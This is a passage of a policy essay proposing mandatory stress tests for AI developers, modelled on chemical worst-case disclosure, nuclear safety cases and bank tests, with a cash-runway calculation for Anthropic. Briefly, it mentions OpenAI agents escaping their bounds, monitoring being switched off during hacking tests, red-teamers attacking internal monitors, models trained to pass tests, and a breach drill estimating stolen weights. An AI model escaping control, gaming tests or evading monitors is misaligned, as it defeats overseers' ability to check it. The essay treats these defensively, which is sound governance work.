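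Companies reporting on climate risk can also draw on published scenarios from bodies such as the International Energy Agency, and they share the 2°C limit as a reference point. AI developers have no equivalent of either. Agreeing on common scenarios and a reference point would help, but most companies reported little about specific climate scenarios even when published ones were available. AI developers would also have to report more often. A report every two years may suit a cement works that will run for decades, but an AI developer could release and replace several models in that time.

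The split between a company's own emissions and those of its suppliers and customers has a parallel in AI. A developer's tests and internal accidents happen inside the company, but much of the harm may come from customers or thieves who use its models. Carbon accounting firms put indirect emissions at 70 to 90 per cent of an average company's footprint, according to California Political Review's *California is at the center of the corporate emissions fight* (2026). Business groups object that companies can't track these emissions accurately through long supply chains. A developer that runs its model on its own servers has an easier task, because it can study how customers use the model. Once it has published the weights, or a thief has stolen them, it knows less about their use than a cement maker knows about its suppliers.

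The Task Force's question about resilience is easier to apply to AI developers because it concerns the company. A developer could calculate how a forced six-month pause in training would affect its cash, just as the cement maker calculated its profit under a higher carbon price. Investors could use the answer if every developer assumed the same length of pause and published its other assumptions. If developers could decide for themselves what to assume and publish, they would probably do what most companies did with climate scenarios.

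## How do chemical and nuclear plants disclose worst-case accidents?

Companies that report on climate risk mostly choose their own assumptions. A chemical site in the United States has less freedom because the government sets many of the conditions for the worst-case accident it must describe. This requirement depends on how much of a dangerous chemical the site holds, so it applies to private companies, publicly traded companies, and public bodies such as city waterworks.

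In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, to which American plants must report their routine pollution. In 1990, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write rules on accidents, and those rules became the Risk Management Program.

### What a chemical site must calculate

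The program covered 11,510 sites in 2023, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). Each site must send EPA a plan that includes its accident history, its prevention and emergency measures, and a worst-case scenario. In that scenario, the site has to consider the largest amount that could escape if a vessel or pipe failed, as EPA's *Worst-case release from smaller process with larger distance to endpoint* explains. For a toxic gas, the calculation has five steps:

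1. Find the largest amount that a single vessel or pipe can hold. If the site has a rule against filling a tank completely, it can use the lower amount.
2. Assume that all of it escapes within 10 minutes. The site can take credit for passive protection, such as a building around the tank, but not for alarms or automatic valves. SCDHEC's *Accidental Releases Analyzing Worst Case Scenarios*, a guide from South Carolina's former environmental regulator, sets out this restriction.
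3. Assume a light wind and stable air, which disperse gas slowly.
4. Calculate how far the gas travels before it thins to a concentration that nearly everyone could breathe for an hour without serious lasting harm. EPA calls this distance the distance to the endpoint.
5. Draw a circle of that radius around the site, estimate how many people live inside it, and note any schools, hospitals and similar places.

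All but the least hazardous sites must also describe a more likely accident, called the alternative scenario. For this scenario, they can assume that alarms and valves work. They must describe one for each toxic substance and one to represent all their flammable substances, according to the rule's text as posted by the compliance firm J. J. Keller. The rule doesn't require sites to give the probability of either kind of accident.

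Suppose that a site has a 60-ton tank and a 40-ton tank of the same toxic gas, and that 1,000 people live on each square mile around it. The formula for the last step is:

*people in the circle = π × distance² × people per square mile*

The figures are invented, and a real site would get the distances from a computer model:

| | Worst case | Alternative scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The larger tank fails | A delivery hose breaks |
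| Gas released in 10 minutes | 60 tons | 1 ton |
| Distance to the endpoint | 5 miles | 0.5 miles |
| Area of the circle | 78.5 square miles | 0.785 square miles |
| People in the circle | About 79,000 | About 790 |

The 79,000 figure counts everyone inside the circle and is not a forecast of casualties. The wind would carry the gas in one direction, so if the cloud covered a twelfth of the circle, it would reach about 6,500 people, many of whom could shelter indoors. Planners find the full circle useful because nobody knows in advance which way the wind will blow.

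The worst case also involves only one tank, so a real accident could be worse. If the site replaced its 60-ton and 40-ton tanks with ten 10-ton tanks, its reported distance might fall from 5 miles to 2, which would cut the number of people in the circle by 84 per cent. Neighbours would be safer if one tank leaked, but an earthquake that broke all ten would release as much gas as one that broke the two original tanks. The site has a reason to shrink its circle, because the lightest rules apply only if no public place lies within the worst-case distance and no accident has caused harm outside the site in the past five years.

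### From open publication to reading rooms

The first plans were due in June 1999, and EPA had intended to post them on the internet. Security officials feared that terrorists would use the scenarios to find the tanks that could hurt the most people. EPA agreed not to post the scenarios on its website, but anyone could still have obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act and posted them. On 5 August 1999, a law stopped officials from disclosing the consequence analyses to the public, according to EPA and FBI's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). Companies still had to explain their plans at local public meetings by February 2000, according to FindLaw's *Don’t Forget Public Meeting For Risk Management Plans*.

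The ban on disclosure was partial, and in August 2000 EPA and the Justice Department issued rules that let people read the analyses on paper in federal reading rooms. EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)* lists the conditions. Visitors show photo identification, sign a sheet and can take notes but not make copies. Each visitor can see the analyses for up to 10 sites a month anywhere in the country, plus all those that could affect the area where the visitor lives or works. Many rooms require an appointment several days ahead, and some states, such as Utah, have no room.

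After the September 2001 attacks, EPA took the rest of the plans off its website, though the 1999 law restricted only the consequence analyses. Volunteers and journalists kept copies online, but the best-known copy has not been updated since April 2018, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists.

What people can learn now depends on who they are and how much effort they make:

| Route | What it gives |
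|---|---|
| Officials with access to the database | The full plan, including the scenarios |
| Federal reading room | The scenarios, on paper and under supervision |
| Freedom of Information request | Some of the rest of the plan |
| EPA's online address search | Whether an accident could affect that address |
| The company | Whatever it chooses to disclose, including its own scenarios |

The address search is a clever compromise because it lets families find out whether they live within reach of an accident without publishing a map of targets. But it doesn't give them enough information to judge whether the site is well run.

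### The rule in 2026

EPA has changed its rules on public disclosure with each administration since 2017. In 2017 it required sites to give certain safety information to anyone who asked. It withdrew that requirement in 2019, arguing that it had given too little weight to security, and restored a narrower version in 2024 for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles. EPA chose six miles because 90 per cent of the worst-case distances for toxic substances are no longer than that. None of these versions would have put the consequence analyses online.

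In March 2024, EPA also launched a public website with most of the other information in the plans. It removed the site in April 2025 after chemical industry lobbyists demanded it, according to The Lever's *The Government’s Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025). In February 2026, EPA proposed to bring the site back without a map and make it searchable only by county or facility name. The proposal would also drop a 2024 requirement that companies answer requests themselves. At the end of November, the website was still offline, according to EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*, and EPA had not announced a final rule. Unless EPA finishes the rule in time, the 2024 requirement will apply from 10 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

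EPA has also postponed a newer requirement that sites plan for worst-case chemical spills into water, from June 2027 to June 2030. It removed references to climate change from that rule, which may narrow the scenarios that sites must consider, according to National Law Review's *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements* (2026).

The security argument for these limits is plausible but hard to test. In 2000 the Justice Department found that collecting scattered public facts in one place helps criminals choose targets. But EPA knows of no new data linking the publication of plans to attacks, and it has cited a 2021 database that records no terrorist attack on a North American processing plant since the 1970s. The absence of recorded attacks doesn't show that publishing the scenarios would be safe, since the government has restricted them almost from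 the start. It is better evidence about the safety of publishing the less sensitive information, which people could obtain in other ways for much of that time.

Cost is a weaker reason for secrecy. EPA estimated that the 2024 requirements to share information would cost $12.8 million a year, or about $1,100 per site.

### Whether accidents fell

Sites reported 147 accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023. There were also fewer sites in 2023, but the rate still fell by about 41 per cent, from 11.9 to 7.0 accidents per 1,000 sites.

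Wider publication probably didn't cause this. The scenarios stayed in reading rooms throughout those years, and EPA withdrew its 2017 disclosure requirement before companies had to comply. Better equipment, workplace safety rules and enforcement could have contributed. The figures also depend on companies reporting their own accidents, and EPA acknowledges finding some that didn't.

The calculations may have improved safety even if few people outside the company read them. An engineer who has to write down that a tank could endanger 79,000 people has a good reason to suggest a smaller one. In 2000 EPA predicted that disclosure would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents. Any reduction is hard to measure, because almost every site had to start at the same time, which left researchers without a natural comparison group of similar sites that were exempt.

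The evidence on emergency preparation is somewhat better. EPA cites a 2025 review, which found that education before a disaster improved people's knowledge and their intention to act. People don't always do what they intend, but they can't prepare for an accident at a plant they have never heard of.

### What the Toxics Release Inventory achieved

Researchers have studied the Toxics Release Inventory much more closely. Companies report each year how much of each listed chemical their plants have released into air, water and land. James Hamilton found that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day EPA first published these figures, in June 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that the companies whose share prices fell most later reduced their reported emissions more than others in their industries. This suggests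 that publication put pressure on managers, though companies with unusually high emissions may also find them easier to reduce.

Reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Some of this fall occurred because plants dropped below the reporting threshold. A plant usually has to report a chemical only if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year. If a plant processes 26,000 pounds and releases 2,000 one year, then processes 24,000 and releases 1,900 the next, its releases have fallen by only 100 pounds. But the inventory shows a fall of 2,000 because the plant no longer has to report. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that such effects could account for up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

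Other laws explain some of the rest of the decline. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and Linda Bui found in 2005 that conventional pollution rules may have caused much of the decline at oil refineries. The reports may also be inaccurate, since many companies estimate their releases instead of measuring them. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with air monitor readings and found that large reported reductions did not always match the measured ones. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in companies' figures also suggested inaccurate reporting.

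Publication probably reduced some emissions, but by much less than the headline figure. The inventory also covers releases that have already happened, so, like the British study of greenhouse gases, it is weak evidence that describing a possible disaster makes it less likely.

### Probabilities and safety cases in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators do ask for probabilities. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which Norman Rasmussen led for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published estimates for two American reactors in 1975. His team broke each accident down into a chain of failures. In the simplest case:

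*chance of an accident = chance that a pipe breaks × chance that the emergency cooling fails*

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Its summary compared the risk that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people with the risk that a meteorite would kill as many.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. The group couldn't say whether the figures were too high or too low. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had correctly identified small leaks and human error as major dangers, though, and both contributed to that accident.

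The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, that would mean about one core melt, but there have been at least five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This comparison is rough, because Chernobyl's design was very different from those in the study and the three Fukushima reactors failed together. Multiplying probabilities can also mislead when failures aren't independent. At Fukushima, the same tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. Anthropic multiplies risk ratings, so its method could have the same weakness.

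In Britain, the operator of a nuclear site writes a safety case, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation assesses. Some AI developers now write safety cases too, but a British nuclear operator can't start up a reactor until the regulator is satisfied. Under the regulator's published targets, a site's yearly risk of an accident that would kill 100 or more people should be below one in 100,000, and ideally below one in 10 million. The operator must reduce the risk further wherever this is reasonably practicable.

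A safety case can still become a formality. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An outside regulator with the power to reject a safety case can guard against this only if its staff know enough to challenge the argument.

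### What AI developers could copy

Tiered access would be the easiest part to adopt. Reading rooms have given the public supervised access to dangerous information for more than 25 years, so even if a scenario is too hazardous to publish, a developer could still show it to some outsiders. The chemical rules give neighbours greater access because they face the danger, but an AI developer's potential victims could be anywhere. Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare system had no way to know that OpenAI's tests could reach them.

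The rule about passive protection would also be useful for AI. A chemical site can't assume in its worst case that an alarm will work, and a developer likewise couldn't assume that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model or that the model would refuse a dangerous request. Not counting on either safeguard would have been realistic in July 2026, when OpenAI ran its hacking tests with reduced refusals and without its automated monitors.

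The calculation itself is much harder to apply to AI. Engineers know how much gas a tank holds, how poisonous it is and roughly how it spreads, so they can estimate the consequences of an accident that has never happened. A 60-ton tank can release at most 60 tons, but a thief can copy a model's weights any number of times. The harm then depends on what people do with the copies and how well their victims defend themselves. Even the boundary of an AI accident is uncertain, as the escape of OpenAI's agents showed.

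A developer could still calculate parts of a worst case, such as how many customers would lose service if it had to withdraw a model. For the rest, a regulator could require every developer to use the same assumptions, as EPA does for wind speed. The results would be comparable, but they could all be wrong in the same way, because nothing like the physics of gas clouds would support them.

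## What could a required stress test of an AI developer look like?

Chemical sites must calculate their worst case under conditions the government sets, and large banks must do the same for a recession. No government requires an equivalent from AI developers, but between 2024 and 2026 researchers proposed most of the parts such a test would need.

### What the existing proposals add

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* sorts information by who should receive it. Developers would tell only the government how they build their models, including the data, computing power and methods used in ongoing training runs. They would tell the government, independent experts and other developers about test results, accidents, near misses and safeguards. A near miss might be an agent that reached the internet without permission but did not attack anyone.

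Only developers that contribute reports would receive them. This gives companies a reason to take part, since a company that stays out won't learn how its competitors' safeguards failed. It isn't obvious whether competitors should see a company's method of aligning a model, because the method is both a safeguard and part of how the company builds the model. The public wouldn't receive the reports, so a stress test with published results would go further than this proposal.

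Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, want standard disclosures that insurers, auditors, customers and investors can use. Their subjects include how a company allocates its computing power and how it tests models against attack. They describe the value of an AI investment as:

*risk-adjusted value = expected return − (aversion to risk × variability of returns)*

In an invented example, an investor expects a return of $10 million, with variability of $4 million and a risk aversion of 1.5. The investment is worth $4 million to him, which is the expected return minus his risk aversion times the variability. If better disclosure halves the variability, it is worth $7 million, so a safe company gains by letting investors see that it is safe. But Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the expected return leaves out harm to other people unless someone adds it, so their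 approach has the same gap as securities law.

Models that developers use internally get the most detailed treatment from Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. They include any model that does sensitive work inside the company, even if customers can use it too. A definition limited to unreleased models would miss a public model that also writes the company's training code. From a longer list, they would start with four questions:

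- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how would it respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training system does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the most useful for a stress test because part of the answer is a number. If the share fell from 80 per cent to 30 per cent between two reports, readers would know that staff had handed over much of the checking, even if every safety test gave the same result. Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of these models changes significantly. They concede that outsiders may be unable to verify the reports.

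*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that cover the whole company, including its security, its internal models and how its leaders make safety decisions. It defines four levels of assurance. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers, because nobody can yet carry out audits at levels 3 and 4. So for some years, a determined company might be able to fool its auditor. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they may be inclined to favour more audits, though they also have the most experience of what companies withhold.

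Someone would still have to decide how much risk is too much. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators set a limit as a probability, such as a chance of no more than 10 per cent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. American aviation rules set a much stricter limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

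A limit of 10 per cent a year is high, because over ten years it would allow a chance of about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one such attack. The risk also depends on whether the limit covers the whole industry or each company. If five developers each reached a 10 per cent limit of their own, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one attack in a single year would be about 41 per cent. Campos and colleagues mean the total risk that society will accept from AI, so a regulator would have to divide it among the developers.

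The company then turns the limit into two things that it can measure, the model's ability and the strength of its safeguards. In a simplified version:

*yearly risk = risk without safeguards × share of attacks that get past the safeguards*

If the risk without safeguards is 40 per cent, the safeguards must stop three-quarters of attacks to bring it down to 10 per cent. If a better model raises the risk to 80 per cent, they must stop seven-eighths. A company whose safeguards can't do this has to pause development. The 40 per cent figure is the weak point. Campos and colleagues would get such figures from a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. For instance, the experts might identify the hacking task that a model would have to complete to raise a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage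 points. This is better than having no figure, but it is still a poll, and the result would look more exact than it is.

### A template

A regulator could combine these ideas with the features that worked in banking and at chemical sites:

| Part of the test | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The regulator writes two or three for all developers each year and can add one for a particular company |
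| Assumptions | The regulator fixes the main ones, and the company publishes the rest |
| Measures of outcome | Cash left, hours to detect and stop an intruder, share of attacks that the safeguards stop, staff available |
| Pass mark | A number that the regulator announces before the test |
| Checker | An accredited auditor with access to records and staff |
| Public part | The scenario, the main assumptions, each company's result and the date on which it expires |
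| Confidential part | Weaknesses, methods of attack and contract terms |
| Consequence of failing | A repair plan within 30 days and repairs within six months, with limits on the model in the meantime if it is dangerous |

A common scenario makes the companies' results comparable, but the regulator also needs an extra scenario for each company. A developer that rents all its computing power has different weaknesses from one that owns its data centres. A single scenario for both would probably be too easy for one of them.

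The company shouldn't choose its own auditor, because an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. One option is for every developer to pay into a fund from which the regulator hires the auditors. Brundage and colleagues would also create an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

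The consequence has to depend on the type of failure. Six months is a reasonable time for a company that runs short of money in the test to raise more or renegotiate its contracts, but a company that can't contain its own agents shouldn't be allowed to keep running them for that long.

### Could Anthropic afford a six-month halt?

Anthropic's share sale makes it possible to try the financial part of the template with real figures. Suppose that on 1 October 2026 a regulator had ordered the company to stop training and releasing new models for six months, while letting it sell the ones it already had. The calculation needs five assumptions:

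1. Anthropic starts with the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments that, according to The Tech Portal, it held on 30 September. The money from its November share sale doesn't count.
2. It pays for half of the $69.8 billion in purchases and leases due within 12 months, which is $34.9 billion. The halt doesn't reduce this, because most of its cloud agreements can't be cancelled. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft their money "regardless of actual usage", in a phrase from the prospectus that thezvi quotes.
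3. Its other costs are $5.6 billion a quarter, or $11.2 billion in total.
4. Revenue would otherwise have stayed at the third-quarter level of $16.96 billion. It falls by a fixed percentage on the first day and doesn't recover.
5. The company raises no money and dismisses nobody, and its lenders don't demand early repayment.

The $5.6 billion is an estimate. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter, so its operating costs were about $17.5 billion. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that these costs included $9.9 billion for computing and infrastructure, which the second assumption already covers, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. The remaining $5.6 billion may include other non-cash costs, so it is probably somewhat too high.

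The result for six months is:

*cash at the end = $131.8bn + revenue − $34.9bn − $11.2bn*

This example assumes that, to pass, the company must finish with enough money to pay its bills for another six months with no revenue. After a six-month halt, that is about $46 billion. The table also shows the result of a year-long halt, for which the pass mark is about $71 billion. The pass mark is higher after a year because Anthropic expects about $447.5 billion of its commitments to fall due before December 2030. Those payments average nearly $10 billion a month after the first year, compared with less than $6 billion a month now.

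| Fall in revenue | Cash after a six-month halt | Cash after a 12-month halt |
|---|---|---|
| None | $120bn | $107bn |
| 25% | $111bn | $90bn |
| 50% | $103bn | $74bn |
| 75% | $94bn | $57bn (fails) |
| 100% | $86bn | $40bn (fails) |
| Pass mark | $46bn | $71bn |

Anthropic could afford the six-month halt even if every customer left on the first day. Small changes in the assumptions would not alter this conclusion. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing capacity through expensive short-term deals. If it had to keep doing so on top of its existing commitments, it would still finish with $76 billion in the worst case.

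A year-long test would be much harder to pass. With half its revenue gone, the company would pass by only $3 billion, and with no revenue it would run out of money after about 15 months. That is shorter than the two to three years one would estimate from the cloud agreements alone, because the amended prospectus lists far larger commitments and this calculation also includes wages and other costs. A regulator could make the results look reassuring by choosing six months or alarming by choosing 12, which is a good reason to publish both.

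The November share sale would change the result. Including a private placement, it raised $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal, although some of that went to existing shareholders. If Anthropic kept even half of the money, it would pass every case in the table.

The fall in revenue is the assumption that matters most, and nobody can know it in advance. Revenue might not fall at all at first. Anthropic told investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute", and a company that isn't training new models can use the spare chips to serve customers. Its revenue had also been growing, from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and nearly $17 billion in the third, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). But customers would begin to leave once competitors released better models, perhaps after several months,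 and they might not return when the halt ended. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, stresses the difference between a planned pause before the next model and an order to withdraw models already on sale. A withdrawal would cut revenue at once, so the lower rows of the table would apply.

Contract terms could improve or worsen the result. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The original May 2026 agreement let either side withdraw on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). The companies have since amended the deal, but if the clause remains and the payments count towards the $69.8 billion, Anthropic could save about $9 billion by giving notice on the first day of a six-month halt. SpaceXAI,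 a competitor, could also give notice when Anthropic was weakest.

Lenders are the largest omission. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, and that the company has warned that slow growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default on its financing agreements. If a fall in revenue let lenders demand early repayment, Anthropic could run short of cash much sooner than the table shows. An auditor would need to read those agreements, and a regulator could require a summary without publishing the terms.

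### Ability and willingness

Anthropic could pass this test and still choose not to pause. It has already dropped its pledge to pause, as Semafor's *anthropic eases ai safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports, and thezvi concludes from the prospectus that it won't slow down alone. In the prospectus, Anthropic also tells investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models, according to Financial Express.

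Anthropic's share price gives its leaders another reason to keep going. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, so a 10 per cent fall would cost shareholders $110 billion, more than twice the total Anthropic would have to pay out during a six-month halt. Staff might also leave. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and it could keep paying them all. But a researcher who joined to build new models might prefer a competitor that was still building them.

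The test is still worth running. On these figures, Anthropic couldn't credibly claim that it can't afford to stop for six months if a regulator or its own trust asked it to. Outsiders can't yet do the same calculation for OpenAI because it hasn't published its prospectus, so OpenAI would have the most new information to disclose under a compulsory test.

### A serious breach of a developer's systems

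The second scenario needs a drill as well as a calculation. CBS News reports that Anthropic has warned investors that outsiders might pressure its employees into sharing sensitive data. In the drill, an engineer under such pressure hands over his login. A team hired by the regulator uses the login to look for the model's weights, then copies a dummy file of the same size. A few senior managers know about the exercise, but the security staff don't.

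The regulator would measure three times:

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The intruder first logs in | Staff recognise an intrusion | 24 hours |
| Time to contain | Staff recognise an intrusion | The intruder can't reach anything | 4 hours |
| Time to notify | Staff recognise an intrusion | Every organisation at risk confirms that it has read the warning | 72 hours |

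The limits are only examples, but recent practice falls far short of them. OpenAI took 83 days to warn Australia about the Medicare breach, and nobody noticed the warning for almost 36 hours, so the time should be counted until the recipient confirms the warning. California already requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as Charnock and colleagues note.

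Detection and containment times can be turned into an estimate of what the thief gets:

*share copied = copying speed × (time to detect + time to contain) ÷ size of the weights*

Suppose that a model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and a thief copies 50 gigabytes an hour. If staff take 24 hours to notice him and six more to shut him out, he gets 75 per cent of the file. If they notice in 12 hours and still need six to shut him out, he gets 45 per cent. But if the company limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes an hour, he gets only 15 per cent, even with the slower response. These numbers are invented, but a strict limit on outgoing data may protect a company more than a faster response does, so a regulator should look at the whole system and not only at how quickly the security team responds.

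The drill should continue after the intruder has gone, to test whether the company has enough staff for the aftermath. If investigating the theft takes 25 security engineers, rebuilding the defences takes another 30 and the company has 40, it is 15 short. This is like a capital shortfall at a bank, except that the company can't hire 15 trusted engineers in a week. The financial test should also include the revenue lost if customers leave because of the theft. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, so losing all five would put it in the 25 per cent row of the earlier table.

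Developers have already accepted parts of such a test. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes that developers share full reports of real breaches, including leaks by insiders, with officials, experts and each other. Other developers could then check whether the same method would work on them.

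### Information hazards and trade secrets

If the published results showed that a company needs 19 days to notice an intruder, thieves would learn how long they have. The public version could instead give a pass or a fail after the company has fixed the problems, while the regulator gets the detection times and weaknesses immediately. Different parts of the government could also receive different details, so that only biosecurity specialists would read about biological weapons. Independent experts could see some of the unpublished details under supervision, as visitors to the chemical industry's reading rooms do.

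This is only a partial answer, because every extra reader is another target for theft. Attackers have already stolen an access key from METR. To reduce the risk, auditors could read the most sensitive pages on the company's premises, and the regulator could keep fewer copies. Some dangerous details should probably still stay with the company, as long as an auditor has seen them.

The risk of disclosure also differs between the two scenarios. Revealing how much cash Anthropic would have after a halt might cause something like a bank run, with customers and suppliers abandoning a developer that failed the test, but it wouldn't help anyone break in or build a weapon. A regulator could reduce the risk of a run by giving the company time to raise money before the result is announced. When supervisors published the results of American banks' stress tests in 2009, the banks had already found more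 than half of their missing capital.

Trade secrets are easier to protect, because a report of an accident can describe what the model did without describing how the company built it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries of how they divide their computing power instead of exact amounts. For example, a developer could set last year's internal use at 100 and report this year's as 160. They are more worried that competitors who see such a jump will hurry to match it. A summary doesn't prevent that, so this figure should probably go only to the regulator.

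### Tailoring to the test

Banks can tailor their business to a known test. An AI developer can also train a model on questions like those in the test, and the model then passes without being any safer. In the breach scenario, a company that knows the date can put its best people on duty that night.

The regulator could publish the type of scenario and the pass mark but keep the details secret until the test begins. Companies would know, for instance, that a drill would involve a disloyal employee, but not when it would happen or which systems the employee would attack. After the test, the regulator could publish the full scenario so that outsiders could criticise it. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming the company's.

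Secrecy makes a test less fair, and American banks had good reason to complain about this. A company that fails a test it couldn't examine may have failed because the test was bad. It should be able to correct factual errors before publication and to appeal, but not to negotiate the conclusion. Secrecy is much less necessary for the halt. If developers adapt to it by holding more cash or signing contracts they can cancel, they have done what the regulator wanted.

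### Legal liability and candour

A company that writes down a weakness creates evidence for anyone who later sues it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* warns that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. The main remedy it proposes is a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability arising from taking part in the reporting scheme.

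If the safe harbour is too narrow, companies will let lawyers rewrite every answer, but if it is too wide, a developer could report a dangerous flaw, leave it unfixed and then claim protection from the people it hurt. A sensible compromise would be to bar claimants from using an honest report as evidence that the company was at fault, but let them sue over the accident and prove their case in other ways. The protection should end if the company lied or ignored a deadline for repairs. Brundage and colleagues likewise want safe harbours for auditing that don't leave a gap in liability.

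A compulsory test would also make it harder for a company to avoid unwelcome evidence, which it can do today by not running a test. It would lose that option if the regulator chose the test and hired the auditor, though it could still choose not to look for problems beyond what the rules required.

### False reassurance

Ireland's two largest banks passed a stress test four months before they needed a rescue. An AI developer could get into trouble even sooner after passing, since it may replace its model within weeks of the result. A hospital might also take a pass as proof that the model is safe to use, when it meant only that the company had enough cash.

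The regulator can partly prevent misreading by wording the result specifically. "Anthropic could pay its bills for six months without new models" is much harder to misread than "Anthropic passed". Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each audit finding and withdrawing the finding automatically when those conditions no longer hold, for example when a new model or a serious accident makes it out of date. The result should also state the level of assurance, so that readers know how much the auditor relied on the company's word.

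Comparing developers' results creates another problem. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may defend weak practices by noting that its competitors' are worse. If its competitors all take 20 days to notice an intruder, a developer that takes 18 would look good in a table of results. A fixed pass mark prevents this, provided the regulator doesn't lower it whenever the whole industry fails. Even a well-designed test would miss dangers that nobody had thought to include.

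### The cost to smaller developers

The cost of a stress test doesn't fall in proportion to a company's size. A test that cost $2 million to prepare would take about 0.003 per cent of a year's revenue for Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate, and 4 per cent for a company with revenue of $50 million. Large developers might welcome a rule that they can easily afford if smaller competitors can't.

Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of their proposal to come at the start, when a company first lists its internal models and sets up its reporting. This is a guess, since they did not estimate the amount. They also describe a 2026 proposal by Delaney and co-authors, which would make the depth of each report depend on how much the risk had grown since the last one. A developer whose models had barely changed could mostly confirm its previous report, which would save effort at companies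 of every size.

Exempting small companies completely would be a mistake, because a small team can train or steal a dangerous model. The regulator could instead decide separately which parts of the test each company must take. The model and security requirements would depend on what the model can do, and the financial requirements on how many customers and suppliers rely on the company. A start-up with a very capable model and few customers would then need the breach drill but could skip most of the financial scenario. The regulator could also supply the spreadsheet and pay for the first drill. The public expense would be worthwhile, because otherwise the regulator would not know how the smallest frontier developers protect their weights.
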